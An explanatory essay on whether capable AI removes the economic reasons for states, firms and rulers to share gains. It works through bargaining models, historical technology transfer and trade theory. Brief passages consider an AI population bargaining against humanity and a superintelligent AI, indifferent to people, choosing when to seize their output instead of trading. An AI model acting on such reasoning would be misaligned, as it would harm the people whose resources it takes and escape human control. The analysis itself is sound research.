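# Does AI remove the economic incentives for powerful actors to share gains?

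## What sharing gains means and why powerful actors have done it

A powerful actor, such as a state, a large company or a ruling group, shares its gains when people outside it end up better off because of what it owns or can do. Most of this sharing has happened because the powerful actor needed something from those people, and has had little to do with generosity. A country with better machines sells some of them abroad because it wants foreign goods in return. A factory owner pays wages because the factory does not run without workers, and a government funds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax.

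AI that can do most work might remove powerful actors' need to share gains. If machines supply the goods, labour and tax revenue that these actors now get from other people, paying those people becomes optional. But the same machines might make dealing with other people so productive that everybody gains, including those with little to offer. Both outcomes follow from the same bargaining theory under different numerical assumptions.

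### How gains reach other people

Trade is the most familiar way to share gains. Two parties exchange because each prefers what it gets to what it gives up, and the *gains from trade* are how much better off they are together than they would be without the exchange. A country can be better at making everything and still gain from buying abroad because its partner has a *comparative advantage* in some goods, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make them.

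Technology also spreads to people, firms or countries that did not develop it, whether by sale, copying, leak or gift. This is called *technology diffusion*. The *leader*, meaning the country or firm with the best AI, does not always choose it. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied and improved on training techniques from US companies. They were *followers*, meaning developers behind the leader, and they gained from the US companies' work without a contract.

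Within a country, most people receive their share of the gains through wages and public spending. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could gradually erode human influence, puts labour's share of US GDP at about 60 percent, where it has stayed for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. The two figures are linked, since consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work.

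The remaining way to share gains is through gifts, such as foreign aid, donated medicines or free licences. For AI, the usual term is *benefit sharing*, which means deliberately transferring money, access or resources beyond what the market would deliver.

The weaker side's leverage depends on the relationship. Countries can withhold goods, raw materials and market access from each other. An AI company's customers can take their money to a competitor, if there is one. Citizens can withhold work, taxes, military service and obedience from a ruler, but few can leave. So an argument that works for one of these relationships may fail for another. For example, an argument that relies on the weaker side being able to leave applies much better to customers than to citizens.

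Powerful actors have had several incentives to keep sharing gains. They need other people's goods and labour, markets to sell into, and the taxes that workers pay. Rulers fear revolt, so they offer people services, money or political rights in return for their consent. An actor that wants cooperation now may also promise to share later, but this helps only if others believe the promise.

The need for labour and taxes has probably shaped ordinary life the most. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' reliance on their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers pushed them towards public education and wider political rights, and that even autocrats need some acquiescence from their people. A *rentier state* relies on its people less because it lives mainly on rents rather than on taxing their work. A *rent* is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use, such as oil revenue far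 above the cost of pumping. The *resource curse* is the disputed finding that resource wealth tends to worsen a country's growth, government or treatment of its people. By analogy, the *intelligence curse* is the claim that AI able to replace labour removes powerful actors' incentive to invest in people.

It is hard to make a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. A company or country that expects AI to make it much stronger faces this difficulty, which is called the *commitment problem*.

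### A model of who gets what

The standard model of such bargains comes from the mathematician John Nash. His paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considers two parties who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, such as two nations trading or an employer negotiating with a union. Nash showed that, under a few assumptions about rational bargainers, they settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. When both can pay in money, the total gain is fixed, so they split it equally, because an equal split makes the product largest.

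Call the stronger party A and the weaker one B. Together they can make S. Apart, A has dA and B has dB. These are their *outside options*, what each gets if it makes no deal with the other. The gains from trade are then S − dA − dB, and B receives

dB + b(S − dA − dB)

where b, a number between 0 and 1, is B's bargaining strength. A gets the rest. Nash assumed equal bargaining skill, which puts b at one half.

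Suppose A and B can produce S = 100 together, while A can make dA = 40 alone and B can make dB = 10 alone. The gains from trade are 50. If B gets half of them plus its own 10, it ends with 35. Now suppose A gets a machine that does most of what it used to buy from B, so that A can make 80 alone while the joint product stays at 100. Only 10 remains to split, and B ends with 15. B gets less because A needs it less, even though B works as hard and as well as before.

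AI would probably raise the joint product too, and then the result can go either way:

| | S | dA | dB | Gains from trade | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| AI replaces most of what B supplied | 100 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| AI mostly helps A and B together | 200 | 120 | 10 | 70 | 155 | 45 |
| AI mostly helps A alone | 200 | 180 | 10 | 10 | 185 | 15 |

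With a joint product of 200, B is 10 better off than before AI if A's outside option is 120, and 20 worse off if it is 180. B loses when A's outside option grows by a larger amount than the joint product, not whenever A becomes more productive. If A's outside option triples from 40 to 120 while the joint product only doubles from 100 to 200, B still gains, because the joint product rises by 100 and A's outside option by only 80. B breaks even when A's outside option is 140, receiving 35 as it did before AI.

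Productivity and self-sufficiency therefore need separate names. An actor is *self-sufficient* when its outside option is nearly as good as the best available deal, so it loses little by not dealing with others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a bargaining model that separates the two. Capability multiplies what an AI can produce, and independence, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of that output it would keep without human help. Because capability multiplies output equally with or without the partner, it doesn't affect whether exchange can leave both sides better off, but independence does. The two parties in the model are humanity and a population of AI systems, but if AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it.

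In the table, independence corresponds to dA divided by S, which is 0.4 before AI and then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The most A would hand over is the remaining fraction of S, which is a tenth when independence is 0.9 and nothing when it is 1. A tenth of a very large product can still be a lot. Mohseni accepts that exchange can keep benefiting the weaker side at high independence if AI has made that side's resources productive enough.

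Bargaining strength, b, can be given a precise meaning. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) treats a negotiation as a series of offers and counter-offers in which both sides lose something by delay. The more patient side gets more, which favors rich actors because they can usually wait. If the offers come quickly, a party that discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets a third of the gains, which would cut B's 35 to about 27.

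Competition matters at least as much. If A can buy the same thing from several identical suppliers, they undercut each other until each gets only its outside option, and Mohseni shows that this holds however badly A needs the thing. Powerful actors can also compete with each other, which shifts gains to their trading partners. In an example from Forethought, US AI companies compete to sell machine intelligence to German manufacturers, who might capture most of the gains.

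A technical dispute about outside options affects the figures in the table. Binmore and colleagues distinguish what a party receives while talks continue from what it could get by leaving them for good. The formula fits the first kind, such as the income of a country that keeps producing at home during a stalemate. An option to leave matters only if it pays more than the party would get by staying, since otherwise the threat to leave isn't credible. If dA and dB are options to leave, a stalemate pays neither side anything, and the parties are equally patient, B would get 50, 20, 80 and 20 in the four cases. These amounts are larger than those in the table, but they rise and fall between the same cases.

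### What the model leaves out

Nash assumed that neither side can affect the other's welfare without its consent, but states and rulers often can. In the earlier case, A alone can make 80 out of a joint 100, and B alone can make 10. If A can also seize B's 10 at no cost when talks fail, the outside options become 90 and 0, and B accepts a deal worth 5. Both sides have agreed and no force has been used, yet B has half of what it would have had if A did not exist. Mohseni makes the general point that bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if bargaining failed, which can be less than it had before the two met.

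Taking things by force has drawbacks, though. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when an AI that is far stronger than people and indifferent to them would trade with them instead of stealing. It trades if they can punish theft. If they can't punish it but can flee to a rival AI, it steals less so as not to drive them away. If they can't flee either, a patient AI still takes only part of their output, because ruined people produce little to take next year. An AI may also have to pay in advance for goods that people would otherwise not bother to make, since it can't steal what doesn't exist yet. The same reasoning applies to rulers, and Thompson draws much of it from earlier work on predatory governments and bandits. But apart from punishment, these restraints all depend on the weaker side making something the stronger side wants, so they would weaken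 along with ordinary trade if A became self-sufficient.

A may also care about *relative gains*, meaning improvement measured against a rival's position. In the case before AI, the deal raises A from 40 to 65 but cuts its share of the combined total from 80 percent to 65 percent. A government that sees B as a future enemy might well refuse. Forethought considers a leading country that faces this choice on a much larger scale, where blocking technology sales lowers its own GDP but raises its share of the world's.

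Finally, A may care about B. Voters, shareholders and heads of state sometimes care what happens to strangers, so B can receive more than its bargaining position would secure. Mohseni represents this as a weight that A puts on B's welfare. Once A is fully independent and B cannot harm it, only that weight can keep B better off than it was at the start. How large the weight must be depends on whether A's desire for resources has a limit. If better AI keeps raising the value to A of each extra unit of land or energy, without bound, the weight has to approach total devotion. If A's desire is limited, a smaller weight is enough. Mohseni treats unlimited desire as a premise that could be false, and whether it holds for human rulers and shareholders is an open question.

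### How capable AI is in late 2026

No country or company is self-sufficient today. Even the companies that build AI still need people for research, the work they have tried hardest to automate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failing three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models.

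AI is improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and more slowly on tasks that require judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks the best models can complete, and its original chart showed this length doubling every four months. The November update showed some abilities still growing exponentially. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

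Essential steps in making computer chips take place in different countries, and Forethought expects that any country trying to do all of them alone would suffer a massive short-term loss of productivity. In the model's terms, dA is still well below S, even for the leader. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that independence will rise with capability. Whether it does will depend on mines, factories and power plants as well as on how capable AI models become.

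## When spreading technology paid the leading country, and when it did not

The worry that AI will remove the incentive to share gains rests partly on the historical claim that leading countries let their technology spread because they profited from selling it. If they mostly tried to keep it and failed, the incentive to share was already weak, and AI takes away less than it seems to. Both happened, and governments also gave away a good deal of technology to strengthen allies.

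### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Britain was the first industrial country, and for more than a century it tried to keep its methods at home. In 1718 Parliament forbade artisans to go overseas, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history. From 1774 it also banned the export of machines. The ban covered any machine, tool or implement for working cotton, steel or iron, along with parts, models and plans, according to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. Under the notice, an officer who seized forbidden tools got half of what they sold for, and a ship's captain who knowingly carried them forfeited £100. A captain of a royal ship also lost his job.

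The bans failed to keep the technology in Britain. Laws of 1774 banned textile workers from travelling to America. Britain feared that Richard Arkwright's spinning machines would end up there, according to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run such machines as an apprentice in Derbyshire, sailed for the United States in 1789 and rebuilt them from memory in Rhode Island. Ten years later William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was making spinning machinery in what is now Belgium. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, the department that ran much of the policy, to show that the policy became more self-contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

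Britain allowed its artisans to emigrate before it lifted its ban on exporting machinery. In 1824 a committee of the House of Commons called the emigration laws "both unjust and impolitic". According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, one of its reasons was that British artisans already abroad were staying there because they believed they would face penalties at home. Ministers who favoured free trade were ready to repeal the laws, and Parliament did so that year. The committee wanted further inquiry on machinery, but a ban on exporting machines protected little once the people who could build them were free to leave.

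Machine makers pressed for repeal of the export ban, and textile manufacturers opposed it. In an 1826 Commons debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, one speaker described makers who could not legally fill foreign orders worth £20,000 while workmen nearby were starving. Many manufacturers thought that exporting machines meant equipping their competitors. The speaker replied that England could grow rich by supplying the whole world with machinery, and that under the ban skilled artisans were leaving daily to make the same machines abroad. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage (1832) similarly called the ban a sacrifice of the people who made machinery, for fear that foreigners would use it to compete with British manufacturers. Parliament ended the remaining restrictions in 1843.

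Trade pushed Britain to share, but the case for selling was strong partly because secrecy was already failing. If foreigners will get the machine anyway, the seller gives up little by selling it. It is also misleading to ask whether Britain as a whole gained from sharing, because machine makers gained from exports while mill owners feared losing from them. Chip companies and security officials now disagree in a similar way about selling AI chips abroad. Britain pulled ahead despite the leaks. According to Forethought, its share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

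### A secret that paid

Some technologies are much easier to hide than a spinning machine. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, recount how the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to help its business, hiding it in medical bags and under surgical drapes. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were standard practice.

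The Chamberlens could profit from keeping their forceps secret because they sold deliveries rather than the tool itself. Customers benefited from the forceps without seeing them, so nobody could copy the design. A maker of spinning machines can't keep them hidden in this way because it sells the machines themselves. The forceps case also shows that an owner can gain from secrecy while others lose. The family earned higher fees, while for about a century other doctors handled the same emergencies with methods that often killed the mother or the child.

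Volvo did the opposite in 1959 with the three-point seat belt. It filed an open patent, so any manufacturer could use the design without paying. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Volvo gave up royalties and perhaps an edge over rivals, but it could still make its living by selling cars. Whether an owner shares a technology depends a lot on whether it can sell what the technology does while keeping the technology itself. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides whether to license a model or keep it secret.

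### American technology for American allies

After 1945 the United States was far ahead of every other economy, and its government paid to spread American methods. The Marshall Plan sent about $13 billion to western Europe between 1948 and 1952. The United States also supplied Italian firms with advanced machinery, mostly on loan terms, and sponsored visits by European managers to American companies. According to UCLA Economics' *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer*, these visits were meant to help Europe recover and to prevent the spread of communism.

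A well-known study of the visits' effects can no longer serve as evidence. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared Italian firms that took part in the programme with firms that lost their places when an unexpected budget cut shrank it. The paper reported that firms whose managers went to the United States performed better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from new machines levelled off. The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on December 1, 2026. In a comment on the paper, Cantoni (2026) had searched the literature and the archives the paper cited, and found no support for its claims that 1,275 managers had travelled and that the programme covered only five provinces. The programme was substantially smaller, and Cantoni could not locate the records on the firms.

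The journal began investigating the paper in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). A font specialist hired by the journal concluded that nine of ten images of supposed 1950s documents contained digital-era text, according to Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction. Researchers had cited the paper hundreds of times, so its fifteen-year figure will probably keep appearing in other work.

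The retraction removes an estimate of how much Italian firms gained, but it doesn't change why the United States wanted them to gain, which matters more here. One motive was commercial. Europe was short of dollars and could not buy American goods until its own industry recovered, and Europeans spent much of the Marshall money on American exports. But the motive was not purely commercial, because the United States did not sell to everyone who could pay. From 1949, it and its allies jointly restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. The United States supplied Italy with machines that it withheld from the Soviet Union because Italy was an ally.

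The United States accepted competition from European firms because a stronger western Europe improved its position against the Soviet Union. This incentive to share for relative gains doesn't depend on needing the ally's workers or goods, so it could outlast a fall in the gains from trade. But it requires a rival, and it gives the leader reason to share only with countries it wants on its side.

### Technology as the price of a market

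Follower countries have also required leaders' companies to hand over technology in return for access to their customers. Economists call this *quid pro quo* policy. By the 1970s many developing countries applied it to foreign firms that wanted to sell or produce locally. Most later relaxed it, but China kept it for much longer. For decades a foreign carmaker that wanted to build cars in China had to do so in a joint venture with a Chinese company.

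*Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) includes such deals in a model of several countries that invest in know-how and use it in factories at home and abroad. In the model, a firm that enters China gives up part of its know-how in return for access to a large market. The firm accepts whenever the market is worth more to it than the know-how, even if it would prefer to enter without giving anything up. The paper estimates the model from data on patents and foreign investment and concludes that China's policy had significant effects on innovation and welfare around the world. The policy also affects firms that have not signed a deal, because a company that expects to hand over its know-how has less reason to develop it.

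Knowledge did reach the Chinese partners. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li, American Economic Review) compared the strengths and weaknesses of different makers' cars and found that Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner came to resemble that partner in quality more than other Chinese carmakers did. Much of the knowledge spread through shared suppliers and workers who moved between firms. Part of what looks like a sale of technology was therefore also leakage, which the foreign firms had foreseen and accepted.

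These deals are the clearest case of technology spreading because the powerful side needed something from the weaker side. They worked partly because foreign companies were competing. A carmaker that refused would have lost the market to a rival, and the technology would have spread anyway. A single seller, or a government acting for all its carmakers, could have held out for better terms. Ralph Gomory, a mathematician who had directed research at IBM, described the resulting conflict between a company and its home country at a 2006 conference, published as the Wilson Center's *New Thinking in International Trade*. He argued that a company may have to build plants abroad to stay profitable, and that doing so may lower its home country's output.

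### How the leader's wages depend on its lead

When companies spread technology for their own profit, their home country may gain or lose. Paul Krugman's *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979) describes a simple world with two regions, North and South. The North invents new goods, and at first only the North can make them. The South later learns to make each good, and production moves there because Southern wages are lower. Making any good takes the same amount of labour in either region, so the North's only advantage is that it can make goods the South cannot make yet.

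Consumers everywhere want some of every good. The more goods only the North can make, the more demand there is for Northern workers, and the higher their wages. If buyers substitute between goods at a moderate rate (an elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1 percent rise in a good's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 2 percent), the result is

Northern wage ÷ Southern wage = √[(nN ÷ nS) × (LS ÷ LN)]

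where nN is the number of goods only the North can make, nS is the number the South can make, and LN and LS are the numbers of workers. In the long run nN ÷ nS settles at the rate of invention divided by the rate of copying. If the number of goods grows by 4 percent a year and the South learns 1 percent of the North's exclusive goods each year, the North ends up with four exclusive goods for every one that the South can make.

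The table shows this for a world of 100 goods in which the South has four times as many workers as the North. The real wage is what a worker's pay can buy, scaled to equal 100 in both regions when their wages are the same.

| Goods only the North can make | Goods the South can make | Northern wage relative to Southern | Northern real wage | Southern real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 6 | 150 | 25 |
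| 80 | 20 | 4 | 160 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 150 | 75 |
| 20 | 80 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Copying always helps the South. It has two opposing effects on the North. Goods that move South become cheaper for Northern buyers, but fewer goods can be made only in the North, so Northern wages fall relative to Southern ones. When the South can make only 10 goods, the first effect is larger, and the North is better off if the South learns to make 10 more. In this example, the North does best when the South can make about 28 of the 100 goods. After that, each additional copied good makes Northern workers poorer in absolute terms.

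Krugman's North can escape this loss by inventing. If the number of goods doubles and the split stays the same, every real wage in the table doubles. If invention stops, the South eventually learns everything and the Northern real wage drifts down to 100, so the North has to keep inventing just to maintain its income. A leader in this position has a good reason to slow copying once copying has passed a certain point. Nobody in the model can do so, because copying happens at a given rate, as it did for much of the period of Britain's bans.

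### When the follower improves in what the leader sells

Krugman's model concerns how many goods the follower can make, while Paul Samuelson asked which goods it gets better at making. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, Samuelson (2004) wanted to correct colleagues who claimed that free trade must leave the United States as a whole better off, whatever happens abroad. Lohr (2004), in *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy*, named Alan Greenspan, Gregory Mankiw and Jagdish Bhagwati among his targets.

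In the example, the United States has 100 workers, each of whom can make 2 units of good 1 or half a unit of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, each of whom can make a twentieth of a unit of good 1 or a fifth of a unit of good 2. American workers are 40 times as productive as Chinese workers in good 1 but only 2.5 times as productive in good 2, so China's comparative advantage is in good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good. Samuelson measures a country's real income by multiplying the amounts it consumes of the two goods and taking the square root.

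Without trade, each country splits its workers evenly between the two goods. The United States makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, for an income of 50, or 0.5 per head. China makes 25 units of good 1 and 100 of good 2, also for an income of 50, but shared among ten times as many people. With trade, the United States makes 200 units of good 1, China makes 200 of good 2, and they swap half their output. Each country then consumes 100 units of each good, and both incomes double.

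| | US income per head | China's income per head |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Free trade, after China becomes four times as productive in good 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Free trade, after China becomes sixteen times as productive in good 1 instead | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the third row, China has become better at making good 2, which it already exports. It now makes 800 units, the price falls to a quarter, and Americans get 400 units for the same 100 units of good 1. A leading country that gave China this technology would double its own income.

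In the fourth row, China has improved in the good that the United States exports. A Chinese worker now makes 0.8 units of good 1 or 0.2 of good 2, the same four-to-one ratio as an American worker. Neither country has a comparative advantage now, so trade stops and American income falls back to its level without trade, even though American workers are as productive as before. World income has still risen by a quarter. In the bargaining model, China's outside option has risen from 50 to 200 while the joint product has risen only from 200 to 250, so the gains from trade have fallen from 100 to zero.

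The leader loses only what it used to gain from trading with the other country, so its income does not fall below what it would be without trade. The other country can lose its gains from trade in the same way. Suppose American workers become sixteen times as productive in good 2, the Chinese export, while nothing changes in China. The two countries again have the same ratio, so trade stops. American income per head is 2.0, and China's falls from 0.1 back to 0.05. The fear about AI is similar, that the leader will learn to make what it used to buy.

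Samuelson called an end to all trade an overdramatic result. An appendix adds a third good, which both countries make at first. When China doubles its productivity in that good, the United States stops making it and imports all of it. Trade grows and world income rises by 19 percent, but American income falls by 21 percent. A leading country can therefore lose from a follower's progress even while buying more from it.

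*Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000), by Gomory and the economist William Baumol, had reached a similar conclusion for industries where large producers have lower costs. Gomory explained the mechanism at the 2006 conference using an example with cloth, wine and kippers. England makes cloth and kippers and buys wine from Portugal. Then Portuguese workers learn to supply kippers to England too. The English pay no more for kippers, but demand for Portuguese workers rises, so Portuguese wine costs more and England can afford less of it. Gomory said the public notices the cheap import and the lost jobs but mostly overlooks the rising price of everything else the country was already importing.

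Gomory and Baumol drew a general pattern from many such cases. When a trading partner is very undeveloped, its progress helps both countries, because it becomes a better supplier and customer. Beyond a certain point their interests conflict, and each further industry the partner wins makes the leader poorer. Krugman's model produces the same pattern for a different reason, which makes it more believable that a leader should want technology to spread, but only up to a point.

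### How often this has happened

Samuelson thought that the spread of technology had often harmed the leading region or country, as when farming moved from the eastern United States to the west, textile and shoe production from New England to the South, and industrial leadership from Victorian Britain to America. At the Wilson Center conference, he judged from economic history, not from a calculation, that American innovation had lowered real living standards in England between about 1880 and 1920, but that the rise of Japan and its neighbours had not lowered them in the United States. He was more cautious in the paper, where the spread of American know-how after 1945 held back American gains. The US share of world output fell from almost a half to perhaps a fifth or a quarter, but Americans kept getting richer.

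Bhagwati, Arvind Panagariya and T. N. Srinivasan replied in *The Muddles over Outsourcing* (2004). They accepted Samuelson's arithmetic, which trade economists had known since the 1950s, but denied that it was relevant to the political dispute of the time. When an American bank hires a call centre in India, it buys a service more cheaply, and the United States gains as it does from other imports. The loss Samuelson described comes from rising productivity abroad, which would happen whether or not the bank hired anyone there. They also doubted that trade shrinks as countries become more alike. France and Germany are very similar but trade heavily, because each sells varieties of cars and machines that the other does not make.

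*The Global Welfare Impact of China* (2014), by Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang, later contradicted Samuelson more strongly. It simulated Chinese growth in a model with many countries and industries. In one version, China's productivity improved equally in all industries. In another, it improved most in the industries where China had been weakest, which is Samuelson's harmful case. Most countries gained more in the second version, for a reason that a model with only two countries can't show. Many other countries were also strong in China's strongest industries, such as clothing, so another productive clothing maker added little. But few countries did well in the industries where China was weakest, so a new producer there was useful to nearly everybody.

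Economists at the conference held a milder version of the same view. Phillip Swagel, then at the American Enterprise Institute, agreed with Samuelson's theory but argued that in practice cheap Chinese manufactured goods had benefited American consumers. Edward Graham of the Peterson Institute warned against basing policy on findings that later theory might overturn.

Samuelson was right that a country can lose this way, but for whole countries such losses have been hard to find. A government looking only at national income would rarely have had good reason to block the spread of technology. Samuelson thought that even when a country does lose, tariffs often amount to "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". Groups within a country can lose even when the country as a whole gains. Economists usually defend free trade by noting that the winners could compensate the losers, and Samuelson asked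 why anybody should be reassured by this without evidence that they do.

The reassuring evidence also depends on countries having reasons to trade with each other. In the many-country simulation, the gains depend on countries being good at different things, and Bhagwati and colleagues rely on countries continuing to want each other's varieties of goods. Neither argument covers a leading country whose machines could make every variety.

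### How much of the spread was a choice

Technology has reached almost every country, regardless of what leaders wanted, and it has arrived faster over time. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013), distinguished two aspects of diffusion, the adoption lag (how long a technology takes to arrive) and the intensity of use (how widely people use it once it arrives).

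They estimated the adoption lag and the intensity of use from the shape of each technology's growth curve. A late arrival shifts the whole curve to the right, while low intensity keeps it permanently below a rich country's curve. Over two centuries the lags in poor and rich countries converged, but the intensities moved apart, so a country can get tractors or computers within a few years of everyone else and still have very few of them. In their model, the two changes together account for about 80 percent of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

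Using a technology takes skills and money that its owner does not supply. Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, followed American multinationals in 40 countries from 1966 to 1994. The technology they transferred raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones, and Xu found that a country needed a minimum level of human capital, roughly its people's education and skills, to benefit. The poorest countries could get the technology but gained little from it, so the leader's consent was not their main obstacle.

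None of these measurements separates technology that leaders sold from technology that followers copied or received as aid, and probably no one could separate them cleanly, since a machine sold abroad can be taken apart and copied. The cases still suggest a rough division between companies and governments. Companies chose most of the transfers made by contract, including British machine exports after the bans and the Chinese joint ventures, and did so for profit. Governments seldom shared technology for that reason. The British government resisted for decades and gave way when the ban was failing and the machine makers were losing orders. The American government after 1945 was much more generous, but towards allies, and while it was restricting exports to its rival.

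Leakage mattered even where it was not the main channel, because it weakened owners' bargaining position. British exporters could argue that foreigners would build the machines anyway, and carmakers in China knew that a competitor would sign if they did not. The Chamberlens faced neither problem and shared nothing for a century. A leader that no longer needs foreign goods or customers loses its trade reasons for sharing technology. But followers have also obtained technology by copying it and because leaders wanted allies, and self-sufficiency does not by itself remove either route.

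## Comparative advantage when AI can do every job

An AI owner whose machines do every job better than people might still buy from people. Under David Ricardo's nineteenth-century theory of comparative advantage, whether the owner does depends on what the machines would otherwise be doing.

### Ricardo's argument with an AI owner

Suppose an AI owner has 100 units of computing power and can trade with 100 workers. Each unit and each worker can make either food or tools.

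| | Food per day | Or tools per day | Tools given up for each unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| One worker | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A unit of computing makes five times as much food as a worker and twenty times as many tools. The workers' comparative advantage is in food because they give up fewer tools per unit of food than the computers do. Suppose each side divides its capacity equally between the two goods without trade. With trade, the workers make only food and sell 100 units for 2 tools each.

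| | AI owner's food | AI owner's tools | Workers' food | Workers' tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 500 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Trade | 500 | 2,200 | 100 | 200 |

Buying the workers' food frees 10 units of the owner's computing, which make 400 extra tools, and the owner pays only 200 tools for the food. Any price between 1 and 4 tools per unit of food leaves both sides better off. If many AI owners compete for the workers' food, the price rises to 4 tools and the workers get all the gains.

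The example relies on four assumptions. Computing has to be scarce, because freeing 10 units is worth nothing to an owner with idle machines. Dealing with the workers has to use up less computing than their food saves. The workers have to keep the land they grow the food on. And taking the food has to use up more of the owner's resources than buying it.

### The optimists' case

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) bases a well-known case for optimism on the scarcity of computing power. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024. One of his examples is an investor who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals. AI has a similar limit because it needs computing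 power, which will always be finite, while human brains and muscles need none.

The full essay, which Smith reposted in 2026 on the blog Noahpinion, illustrates this with numbers. An amount of computing that produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment might produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. Using the computing for the appointment wastes $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value.

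Technologists often reply that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society will also want more from AI, so computing will still have more valuable uses than doing people's jobs. If income per person reached $10 million, people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

But customers who can afford $2,000 still won't pay it if an AI offers an equally good appointment for $50. Smith's argument explains why people might keep working, but their pay depends on how much computing it would take to replace them.

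### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, has modeled what this means for wages in the long run. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes that AI can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, if it gets enough computing, and that the world's stock of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and might include producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. *Supplementary* work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests it might include crafts, hospitality and live performance.

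AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. If medicine and engineering are both bottlenecks and AI does only engineering, then as computing grows, engineering grows with it while the number of medical appointments stays fixed. Eventually one more appointment is worth more than the engineering that the same computing could do, and AI starts seeing patients. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which requires only one of the two sides to specialise. A large country that trades with a small one often makes both goods, and its costs then set the price. The AI owner in the tables also makes both, using 40 units of computing for food and 60 for tools.

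From then on, a worker is worth the computing that they save. In the example, one worker's daily food would take a fifth of a unit of computing to make, and that fifth could make 8 tools instead. No owner will pay a worker more than 8 tools a day. Restrepo's general formula is

wage = A × c

where c is the computing needed to replace the worker in the task that is hardest for AI to copy, and A is what one more unit of computing adds to output. Workers in supplementary jobs that AI leaves to people earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate them.

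The same reasoning limits labour's share of income. The 100 workers are worth 20 units of computing, so when the owner has 100 units, they can earn at most 20/120 of total income, or about 17 percent. That limit falls to about 2 percent with 1,000 units and 0.2 percent with 10,000, even though their wage is still 8 tools a day. In Restrepo's model, labour's share falls to zero because computing grows while the number of people stays the same, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computing.

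Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, a total that might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. By these estimates, 8 billion human brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. This comparison is rough at best, because an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do a particular job.

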